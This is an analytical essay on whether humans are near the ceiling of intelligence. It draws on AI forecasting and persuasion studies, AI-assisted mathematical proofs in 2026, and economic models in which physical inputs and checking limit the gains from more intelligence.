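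Researchers can measure the chances of different outcomes in a game by replaying it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Its researchers can replay the game many times from the same moment and see how often each outcome follows. They mainly want to know how well AI predicts the effects of a decision, but the same method could show how far any forecaster is from the best possible accuracy, at least for events inside the game.

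Real forecasters still seem to have some room to improve. Two perfect forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability, but the Pros and the machines often disagreed. The Pros did better on 64 per cent of questions, and Metaculus reports that many of the machines' wins were by larger margins. If you average two forecasts, the Brier score of the result is better than the average of their two scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. If two equally good forecasters differed by 20 percentage points on every question, averaging their forecasts would improve the score by 0.01. That gain is small, but it shows that when experts disagree, at least one of them could usually do better.

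Some mistakes are also repeatedly in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. If they keep doing so, better forecasters could correct the error. But some experts think these failures should count as one, because different AI abilities tend to improve together.

Skill can also extend how far ahead people can forecast. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The ordinary forecasters' results were therefore not the limit. AI systems mostly forecast events a few months away, and nobody has tested them properly over years or decades, where human judgement may still be better.

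Machines also have an advantage in finding information. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes how its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. The forecaster says the system does a week of human research in half an hour. But it fails to open some web pages that people can read, which suggests that simple repairs would improve its forecasts.

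### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Their experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in rating with the change after a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

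The humans had good reason to try hard, since the best persuaders in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose which proposals everyone would argue for.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 |
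| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 people | about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research, and practice | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | two more sessions of four hours | 9.7 |
| AI systems | instructions to argue from information | about 13 |

Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a machine, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. No human's estimated effect was as large as the machines' average. During the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could easily have been chance.

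Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers were typing, so they may do better in person.

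These results don't contradict the prediction about persuasion either. Supporting a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made the same objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give £20 to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. A proper test would require persuading people to do something that really harmed them, which no ethics committee would allow. Humans can sometimes persuade people to do such things, since Americans reported losing more than $16 billion to internet crime in 2024, much of it to investment scams. We don't know whether machines would be much better at it.

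But if Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a nearby limit applies to persuasion in general, these results are strong evidence against it. Even with practice, money and coaching, world-class debaters were well below what was possible in a short written conversation. The machines led the coached debaters by 4.1 points in the experiment where they competed directly. The gap between these debaters and the best possible persuader is at least that large, and may be much larger, because nobody knows how persuasive such a persuader would be.

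The machines' advantage came mainly from speed, the one human weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor had called irrelevant in most areas. An AI message averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made only 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and false claims appeared to work about as well as true ones.

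At equal speed and length, the machines were no more persuasive than the debaters, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the machines understood people better. It is also only weak evidence that skilled humans are near the limit of how persuasive 50 words can be, because the researchers chose the AI's strategy for its success in earlier work and then shortened its messages. A system trained specifically to write short messages might do better.

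Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months later, the machines' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Someone who wants to change people's beliefs permanently would gain much less from the machines than the first results suggest, but a campaign that reaches voters in the week before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote.

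## What humans had missed

Forecasting and persuasion are old human skills, but there may be valuable things that nobody has discovered how to do. People could therefore be far from the ceiling even if they were nearly perfect at every skill they have.

### Gains in sight and out of sight

Nature already does many things that people can't, which proves that physics allows them. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, while the oldest person on record died at 122. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a lost leg.

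None of them proves that a lack of intelligence is what holds people back. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a capsule of hydrogen and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy out, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Better ideas might close that gap, or closing it might take decades of expensive building however good the ideas are. In the second case, the limit would be time and money rather than intelligence.

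The participant in the 2023 thread, who thought foreseeable gains would surprise nobody, gave a chess example. You can't predict how Magnus Carlsen will beat you, but if you knew he would have to develop nuclear fission to do it, you could plan for that much more easily. This is a reasonable point about safety, at least when the only route to a goal is large and visible.

Fission itself is a poor example of a gain that people saw coming. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, so in one sense people already had the goal in mind. But in 1933 the leading expert, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in 1938 without looking for it, and less than seven years later the United States used it to destroy two cities.

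People can also be surprised when someone reaches a goal they already knew about. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists, including Hahn, in a country house and secretly recording them. Most of them had worked on fission during the war. When the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb was atomic.

People can't name some gains until someone makes them. Before Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a glowing screen in 1895, nobody had listed a photograph of the bones in a living hand among useful inventions. We can't list the gains of this kind that remain, but we can look at questions that people had asked clearly and worked on for years, and check whether machines found answers that those people had missed.

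### Proteins and matrix multiplication

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists could work out a protein's shape in the laboratory, but this often took months or years. For about fifty years they also tried to predict the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested their methods on shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best entrants scored about 40 out of 100 in 2016, and DeepMind's AlphaFold scored 87 in 2020.

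AlphaFold depended on decades of human work, because it learned from about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had slowly worked out. For most proteins, it did a job that laboratories could already do, but far faster. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins.

In May 2025, AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, improved on a method for multiplying matrices that mathematicians had been trying to beat for 56 years. Matrices are grids of numbers, and computers multiply them constantly. The school method for two 2 by 2 grids takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice to 4 by 4 grids takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It used a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, scored each version automatically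 and built on the best ones. Anyone can check the method by multiplying out the algebra.

One multiplication saved in 49 sounds trivial, but the method also works when each entry is itself a grid, so the savings compound. For grids of 4,096 by 4,096, which is six levels deep, it needs about 12 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. (Mathematicians already had methods that are faster still in theory, but only for grids too large to be practical.)

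DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than fifty mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Humans had definitely not found the best possible answer to the problems where it did better. Where it only matched the best known answer, that answer may be the best possible, or the system may have got stuck where people did.

OpenAI now claims to know the limit for very large grids. *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות*, in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, reports that the company presented a faster method in October 2026. In November it announced a proof that no method can be faster in the kind of computation it considered. Outsiders have not yet fully verified the proof.

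### A rule that can't be reversed

The clearest case of something humans missed is short enough to check by hand. It concerns rules that take three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and return three new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a rule sends each point in space to a point in space. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point, with a minus sign if it also produces a mirror image. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a rule whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere can always be reversed by another rule of the same kind. The Jacobian conjecture is that it can, in any number of dimensions.

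Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates the refutation to 19 July 2026. That day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a rule in three dimensions that breaks the conjecture. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives it in full:

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

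*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the first point, *x* and *y* are zero, so *f*₁ reduces to *z*, which is −1/4. For the second, *xy* is −3/2, and *f*₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, which no function can do, so the conjecture is false.

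Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude with work that led to the map. Gao extends the result to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional case is still open, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026).

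People had overlooked a three-line answer for 87 years, though it wasn't beyond their abilities. Within four days David Speyer had given a geometric explanation, in which the map sweeps out the tangent lines of a curve. In September van den Essen (2026), who wrote a standard book on the subject, published a note titled *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. In it he thanks a colleague for sending him Alpöge's example, and such a method is much easier to find once a counterexample is known.

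### The proofs of autumn 2026

The later results are far too long to check by hand, so confidence in them rests mostly on Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI writes out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against the basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Somebody still has to check that the statement at the top of the file matches the original problem.

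The first of these results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Since Jean Leray's work in 1934, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI agents had found a flow that breaks down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

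About 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once and found the answer 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model then spent 17 hours writing and checking the Lean version. The company's staff steered the search by telling some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof, moving agents over from other problems when this one looked promising, and passing the best ideas from group to group.

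The table gives the main claims of the autumn and the checks on them by early December 2026.

| Claim | Announced by | Open since | Checks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids can break down under an outside force | OpenAI | 1934 | Lean accepts the code, but it doesn't match the written paper |
| Fluids can break down without one | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | 1934 | no reported check from outside the team |
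| The Kakeya conjecture, about turning a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension | OpenAI | 1970s | proof public, experts still studying it |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI | 1999 | proof public, experts still studying it |
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | OpenAI | 2000, as a prize problem | five physicists accept the Lean code, written proof unpublished |
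| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Alpöge, with Claude | 1859 | certified by Lean experts |

The mismatch in the first row came to light in October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. For the version without an outside force, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate that has not yet been released.

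The Exponential Time Hypothesis matters most for the argument about ceilings, because it is a claim about a limit. Many puzzles come down to finding *n* yes-or-no answers that together satisfy a list of short conditions. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis says that every method needs at least 2^(*δn*) steps on the hardest large puzzles, for some fixed number *δ* above zero. If it is false, there are methods with *δ* as small as you like. With 100 answers to find, a *δ* of 0.5 means about 10¹⁵ steps, and a *δ* of 0.1 means about a thousand. The new methods may have so much fixed overhead that nobody can use them. But if the disproof holds up, researchers had spent decades assuming a limit that was higher than the real one.

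The Riemann hypothesis is about how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a smooth estimate. Alpöge published his proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem correctly stated the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize.

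OpenAI also released a large batch of less famous results on 6 October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says the batch contained 722 manuscripts, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single agent answering a single prompt. Many have Lean versions. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes checking that all the Lean files were internally consistent, without claiming to understand them.

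The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made real progress on hundreds but failed on most. Open problems also differ greatly in how much attention they have had. Thousands of people have thought hard about the Riemann hypothesis, but many open problems have never had a week of anyone's full attention. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, some famous and some hardly touched. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, recently proved one of them as part of the same run of AI successes.

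Companies can also choose which successes to announce. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI added a set of open Erdős problems to its FrontierMath tests. The set is useful because it was fixed in advance, so failures are visible too.

### Sooner or never

Suppose a machine solves a problem in year *t*, and humans without AI would have solved it in year *T*. The machine has brought the answer forward by *T* − *t* years. If humans would never have found the answer, *T* is infinite, but no amount of waiting can prove that it is.

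Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of *T*. If a problem has survived *N* years of attempts, and we begin with no idea how likely it is to fall in any one year, the chance that it survives another *m* years is

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + *m* + 1).

For the Jacobian conjecture, *N* is 87, and the chance falls to a half after another 88 years. For the Riemann hypothesis, that takes 168 years. The rule doesn't account for what mathematicians have learned or how many more of them there are now, so it probably overestimates the wait.

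Humans may have been close to proving the Riemann hypothesis themselves. Alessandro Masullo had worked without AI for almost twelve years on a proof of a more general statement, and planned to spend another year on it (Rzeczpospolita, *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*). He released his 940-page draft within hours of Alpöge's announcement. If his proof works, the machine was about a year ahead of him. But readers using AI models soon reported problems with it, and page 522 still has a note reminding him to state and prove the main theorems, so the draft doesn't show that humans were about to succeed.

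Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official description of the Yang–Mills problem, gives better evidence for "sooner". The new proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Witten as saying that with "ten Balabans" the proof would have been done by the 1990s. On his account, the work was within human ability but lacked skilled people. He thinks the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far from solved.

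The length of a proof is weak evidence of whether humans could have found it. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000, which means most of the original was padding.

The stronger claim needs a different kind of evidence. One test would be to keep a machine's proof secret and tell mathematicians only that the problem has an answer. If good teams failed for decades while solving other problems of about the same age, it would be hard to believe that the machine had merely been quicker. A working device designed by a machine would be an even better test. If engineers could take it apart but still couldn't build another, or couldn't find the principle behind it, the machine would have done something they couldn't.

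The ideas in the proof are also evidence. In March 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If experts find such an idea in the proof, and it has no human forerunner, the case for a difference in kind will be stronger than if Claude patiently combined known methods. Alpöge says that he chose the approach himself, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps he hasn't yet mastered. Nobody understands the proof well enough to say how new those steps are. Even a wholly new idea wouldn't settle the matter, because humans have invented new types of mathematics many times.

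The cases we have are therefore much better evidence of an advantage in speed than of one in kind. The strong reading of the argument for a ceiling still fails, because a gain that people would have reached in 2110 was unavailable to them in 2026.

Defenders of that reading would have a stronger case if they questioned the value of these gains. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, and Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work. Theorems like these give people little practical power. Faster ways of computing, new drugs and new materials might give them much more, but no proof can show that a drug works.

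### Where checking is slow

Mathematics suits machines unusually well because wrong answers are easy to discard. A system can try a million arguments, use Lean to reject the bad ones, and practise on the rest. Programming is similar, since a computer can run the code against tests. The writer Clifford Sosin, quoted in Noahpinion, says that such fields are easy because answers are easy to verify, and that reasoning alone doesn't produce new facts. The newsletter Understanding AI raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and code.

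In a laboratory, each test may take weeks and use up material, and when an experiment fails, it is often unclear whether the idea or the equipment was at fault. A system that is right once in a million tries is very useful if checking a guess takes a second of computing, but useless if it takes a month of a biologist's time. Protein folding falls between these extremes because biologists had already done the slow work and left a huge store of correct answers to learn from, which few sciences have.

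It is also harder to tell what the machine contributed in laboratory science. On 23 September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

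If the group is right, humans had not missed this enzyme system, and Claude at most helped to interpret or extend their work. That help might still be valuable, but it would be evidence that Claude is a useful assistant, not that it made a discovery beyond human reach. To judge Claude's contribution, we would need to know exactly what the group told Claude, what Claude said that the group didn't already know, and which experiments confirmed it.

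OpenAI faces a milder version of the same doubt. It began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours about work by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped train its models. This doubt affects only who deserves the credit, because anyone can check the proof in Lean.

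The large gains in science may come from problems that neither proof nor simple laws can solve. Noahpinion suggests that some parts of the world follow "cloud laws", regularities that are real and usable but too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. Language seems to be one case, since linguists never found rules that produce natural speech, yet language models produce it. Turbulence or the behaviour of economies is perhaps another. Such laws would be good candidates for what humans would never have found alone. Researchers could test for them fairly easily by having a machine predict what a turbulent flow or an economy will do, then comparing its record with that of the best human theory on cases that were not used to develop either.

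## More minds, faster minds and what holds them back

As far as anyone can tell, the machines that solved old problems in 2026 succeeded mainly by working fast and in large numbers. If no mind can think much better than the best human, nobody can build the vastly superior intellect that Good imagined. Machines might still think faster than people, remember more, and exist in much larger numbers, but how much they gained from this would depend on what else they needed.

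### Copying a von Neumann

One commenter in the 2023 thread grants that other people would eventually have reached the results of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to found game theory and design early computers. The commenter then supposes that von Neumann had the best mind physics allows, and that someone could run it 100,000 times faster. In one month, it would have about 8,300 years to study everything people have ever recorded. (The commenter mistakenly wrote 12,000.) If someone then made a thousand copies and gave each a different problem, together they would do more than eight million years of thinking in the following month.

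The writer claims only that the copies would need less new data and fewer materials than almost anyone else, not that they would solve everything. Some problems need new data, and some solutions need materials that the copies wouldn't have.

Nobody knows whether such a mind could run 100,000 times faster. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each working at only 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing this. Even at 10 times human speed, a million copies working day and night would do as much thinking as 42 million people working forty-hour weeks. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018.

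Thinking faster helps more than adding people when each step of a job depends on the one before. A thousand mathematicians can't divide up a proof like that, but one who thinks a thousand times faster would finish it a thousand times sooner. Adding people works for jobs that can be split up. A thousand people can search a thousand archives in the time one person needs to search one.

Copies also share their mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If 101 identical copies all make the same errors, their vote will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Their owners can reduce the overlap in errors by training the copies differently or giving them different instructions. OpenAI gave different instructions to its Navier–Stokes agents, which put in up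 to a hundred years of combined working time in under four days.

A larger memory can lead to discoveries without any improvement in reasoning. Someone who reads one medical paper a day for forty years will have read about 15,000, out of tens of millions. Researchers studying fish oil had reported that it thinned blood, while those studying Raynaud's syndrome, which makes fingers go cold and numb, had reported that patients' blood was too thick. The two groups hardly ever cited each other. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed the connection and suggested treating the syndrome with fish oil. The reasoning was easy for anyone who had both sets of papers in mind, and a small clinical trial later supported his suggestion.

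### Knowledge that nobody can write down

People pass on what they know very slowly. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speakers of 17 languages all convey about 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on a terabyte would take 6,500 years of talking, while a fast link between two computers can carry it in under two minutes. This comparison slightly understates what speech can convey, because a short sentence can draw on much that the listener already knows.

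Human projects often have to wait for the one person who understands some vital part. *Intermediate Superintelligence* says a team of AI systems could copy that member, memories included, as often as needed. The members also wouldn't tire or fall ill, and if their makers had trained them well, they wouldn't hide problems or play office politics. The post estimates that such advantages might make AI systems several times as productive as people of equal intelligence and experience.

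The economist Noah Smith argued in 2026 that machines could transform the economy even if Chollet is right that human intelligence is already near the ceiling. One reason is that companies can build more computers, but nobody knows how to raise the birth rate much.

Another is that machines might pick up skills that nobody has managed to write down. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced lithography machines. Smith says nobody at Zeiss could fully explain how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees who don't always notice what they are doing. Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have built up similar tricks over forty years. Smith suggests that an American refiner could catch up by recording its plant and workers with cameras and sensors. An AI system could study the recordings and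 suggest many small changes, and the refiner could keep those that worked.

That would be a large gain from handling data quickly, without exceptional intelligence. But it is still only a proposal. The refiner would have to try each change on real ore, and the chemistry determines how long each batch takes. Sensors might also miss the cues an experienced worker responds to.

Smith's third reason is the "cloud laws" that no person could grasp. He uses them to answer Chollet's claim that external tools can make up for a small memory. A group can pool only what its members notice and put into words. If a pattern is spread thinly over millions of measurements, each person may see too little of it to report anything.

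### When thinking is half the work

A carpenter spends 30 minutes planning each chair and 30 minutes carving it, so she makes one chair an hour. If she learned to plan ten times faster, each chair would take 3 minutes to plan and 30 to carve, and she would make 1.82 chairs an hour, an increase of 82 per cent. Even if planning took no time, she would make only two chairs an hour, because each would still take 30 minutes to carve.

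Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical input, *P*, and an intelligence input, *I*. The physical input covers anything that someone or something has to do in person, including surgery and classroom teaching, while the other covers work that people could do remotely. Output is

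*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1 − *τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

The weight *τ* sets how important the physical input is, and *ρ* sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *ρ*). When the elasticity is near zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, but when it is high, plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other.

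With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, *ρ* is −1 and the formula becomes

*Y* = 1 / (½/*P* + ½/*I*).

This is the carpenter's sum, with *P* as her carving speed and *I* as her planning speed. If *P* stays at 1 and *I* rises from 1 to 10, output is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. If *I* rises without limit, the second term approaches zero and output approaches 2. In general, whenever *ρ* is negative, output can't exceed *τ*^(1/*ρ*) × *P*, however much intelligence there is.

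The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table starts from an output of 1, with equal weights and a fixed physical input.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 1.33 | 3.72 | no limit |

Kording and Marinescu use 0.6 as their main estimate, so in their model the returns to intelligence eventually fall to nothing, which they call intelligence saturation. But nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical work. They took the figure from studies of how easily American manufacturers replace workers with machines, reasoning that machines are more like the physical input and workers more like the intelligent one.

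The weight, *τ*, matters just as much. Kording and Marinescu set it at 0.2 for illustration. With that value and equal starting amounts of both inputs, unlimited intelligence multiplies the economy's output by about 11. Output is still limited, but an elevenfold increase would hardly show that humans had already achieved most of the gains intelligence can bring.

Kording and Marinescu also note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even as computers became vastly cheaper. In a Danish study, workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. A physical bottleneck would explain both results, but so would machines that weren't yet very capable or firms that hadn't yet learned to use them.

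A more basic objection is that thinking can change how much a physical input achieves. An old filament bulb gives about 15 lumens of light per watt of electricity, while better physics and engineering have produced good LEDs that give 150. There is a ceiling here too, since perfectly efficient white light would give roughly 300 lumens per watt. But people can find that ceiling only by studying light, not by fitting a formula to factories that made the old bulbs.

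### Making more of the scarce input

The carpenter could also use her spare time to design a carving machine. *P* in the formula would then no longer be fixed. If ten times the intelligence also doubles the physical input, output is 3.33 instead of 1.82. With unlimited intelligence and twice the physical input, it is 4 instead of 2, because the limit is still twice *P* and rises with it.

Robots that build robots would make a much larger difference. If they doubled the physical input every year, the limit on output would rise about a thousandfold in ten years. Intelligence still could not replace physical work, but the need for physical work would no longer keep output near its present level.

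So far, robots have improved much more slowly than AI. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 thirty years later, halving roughly every 13 years. The price of getting an AI system to do a given task has been halving about every six months. This supports their claim that physical work will be the bottleneck for some time, but a large workforce of AI engineers might bring the price of robots down much faster.

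Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that robots might one day replace people in physical work on a large scale. They answer that we could then redraw the line between the two sectors, with everything machines do cheaply in one and whatever people still do better in the other, and the same equations would apply. This is a reasonable way to think about wages, but a much weaker defence of the ceiling. Output would be limited only if the tasks left to people were essential to everything else, and the formula doesn't guarantee that any such tasks would remain.

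### Experiments take time

Amodei lists five things that can limit results when intelligence is plentiful. He distinguishes the short run from the long run because intelligence may eventually provide a way around an obstacle that it can't remove at first.

| What holds results back | Example | What more intelligence could do in time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells grow at their own pace | find faster tests that don't need live animals |
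| Lack of data | particle physicists can't tell which theory is right | help to build a bigger accelerator |
| Complexity and chaos | three bodies orbiting one another | predict only slightly further ahead |
| Human rules and habits | laws on drug trials | design better trials, or argue for better laws |
| Laws of physics | nothing travels faster than light | nothing |

Amodei thinks intelligence would still speed up biology enormously. He attributes more than half of the field's progress to about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. He thinks ten times as many might be possible with more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, often with little money, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or equipment. The discoveries also often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR,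 part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

Some of that delay was due to missing data, though. Biologists recognised CRISPR as an immune defence only in the mid-2000s, after they had sequenced enough viruses to see that bacteria were storing pieces of them. A more intelligent biologist in 1990 might have guessed this, but couldn't have confirmed it without the sequences.

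Kelly puts the point much more strongly. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism". If physicists were a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider, he says, they would learn nothing new. Reading everything ever published about the human body wouldn't reveal how it works, because the papers contradict each other and only further experiments can show which are right. He thinks simulations can't replace experiments, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and somebody has to check against reality that the omission didn't matter.

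He is right that thinking can't replace experiments, but it can greatly reduce how many we need. Suppose one of twelve coins is fake, and either heavier or lighter than the rest. Someone with a balance who compares the first coin with each of the others in turn may need eleven weighings to find the fake and tell whether it is heavy or light. A better plan never needs more than three. No mind could guarantee an answer in two, because there are 24 possible answers and two weighings can have only nine different results.

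We rarely know how many experiments in real science are like those last three. Swanson's fish oil hypothesis shows that published papers can contain useful ideas nobody has noticed, which Kelly seems to underrate. But without the clinical trial, nobody would have known whether the idea worked.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Programming is a good place to look for a bottleneck, because AI has changed it more than almost any other job and websites record each stage of the work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They compared programmers who had started using AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. The tools ranged from ones that complete a line as the programmer types to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

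Programmers save finished pieces of work as "commits". With all the tools together, they made 180 per cent more commits but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more software. The gains shrink even more sharply when measured from lines of code. Agents that work under a programmer's supervision raised the number of lines changed by 741 per cent, but releases by only 20 per cent.

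People might simply start using new tools when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at two products without AI. Programmers who adopted these were more active at first, but the lasting increase was zero for one product and 23 per cent for the other, far less than the AI tools produced.

The explanation Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to check the code, combine it and decide when it is ready. They fitted a formula like Kording and Marinescu's to each stage of the work and estimated an elasticity of 0.25. Let *θ* be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it gets 1 per cent more from the stage before. If the elasticity is 0.25 and the supply from the stage before becomes unlimited, Demirer and colleagues' model implies that the stage's output is multiplied by

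(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3).

When *θ* is one half, that is 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 per cent if the amount of human checking stayed the same.

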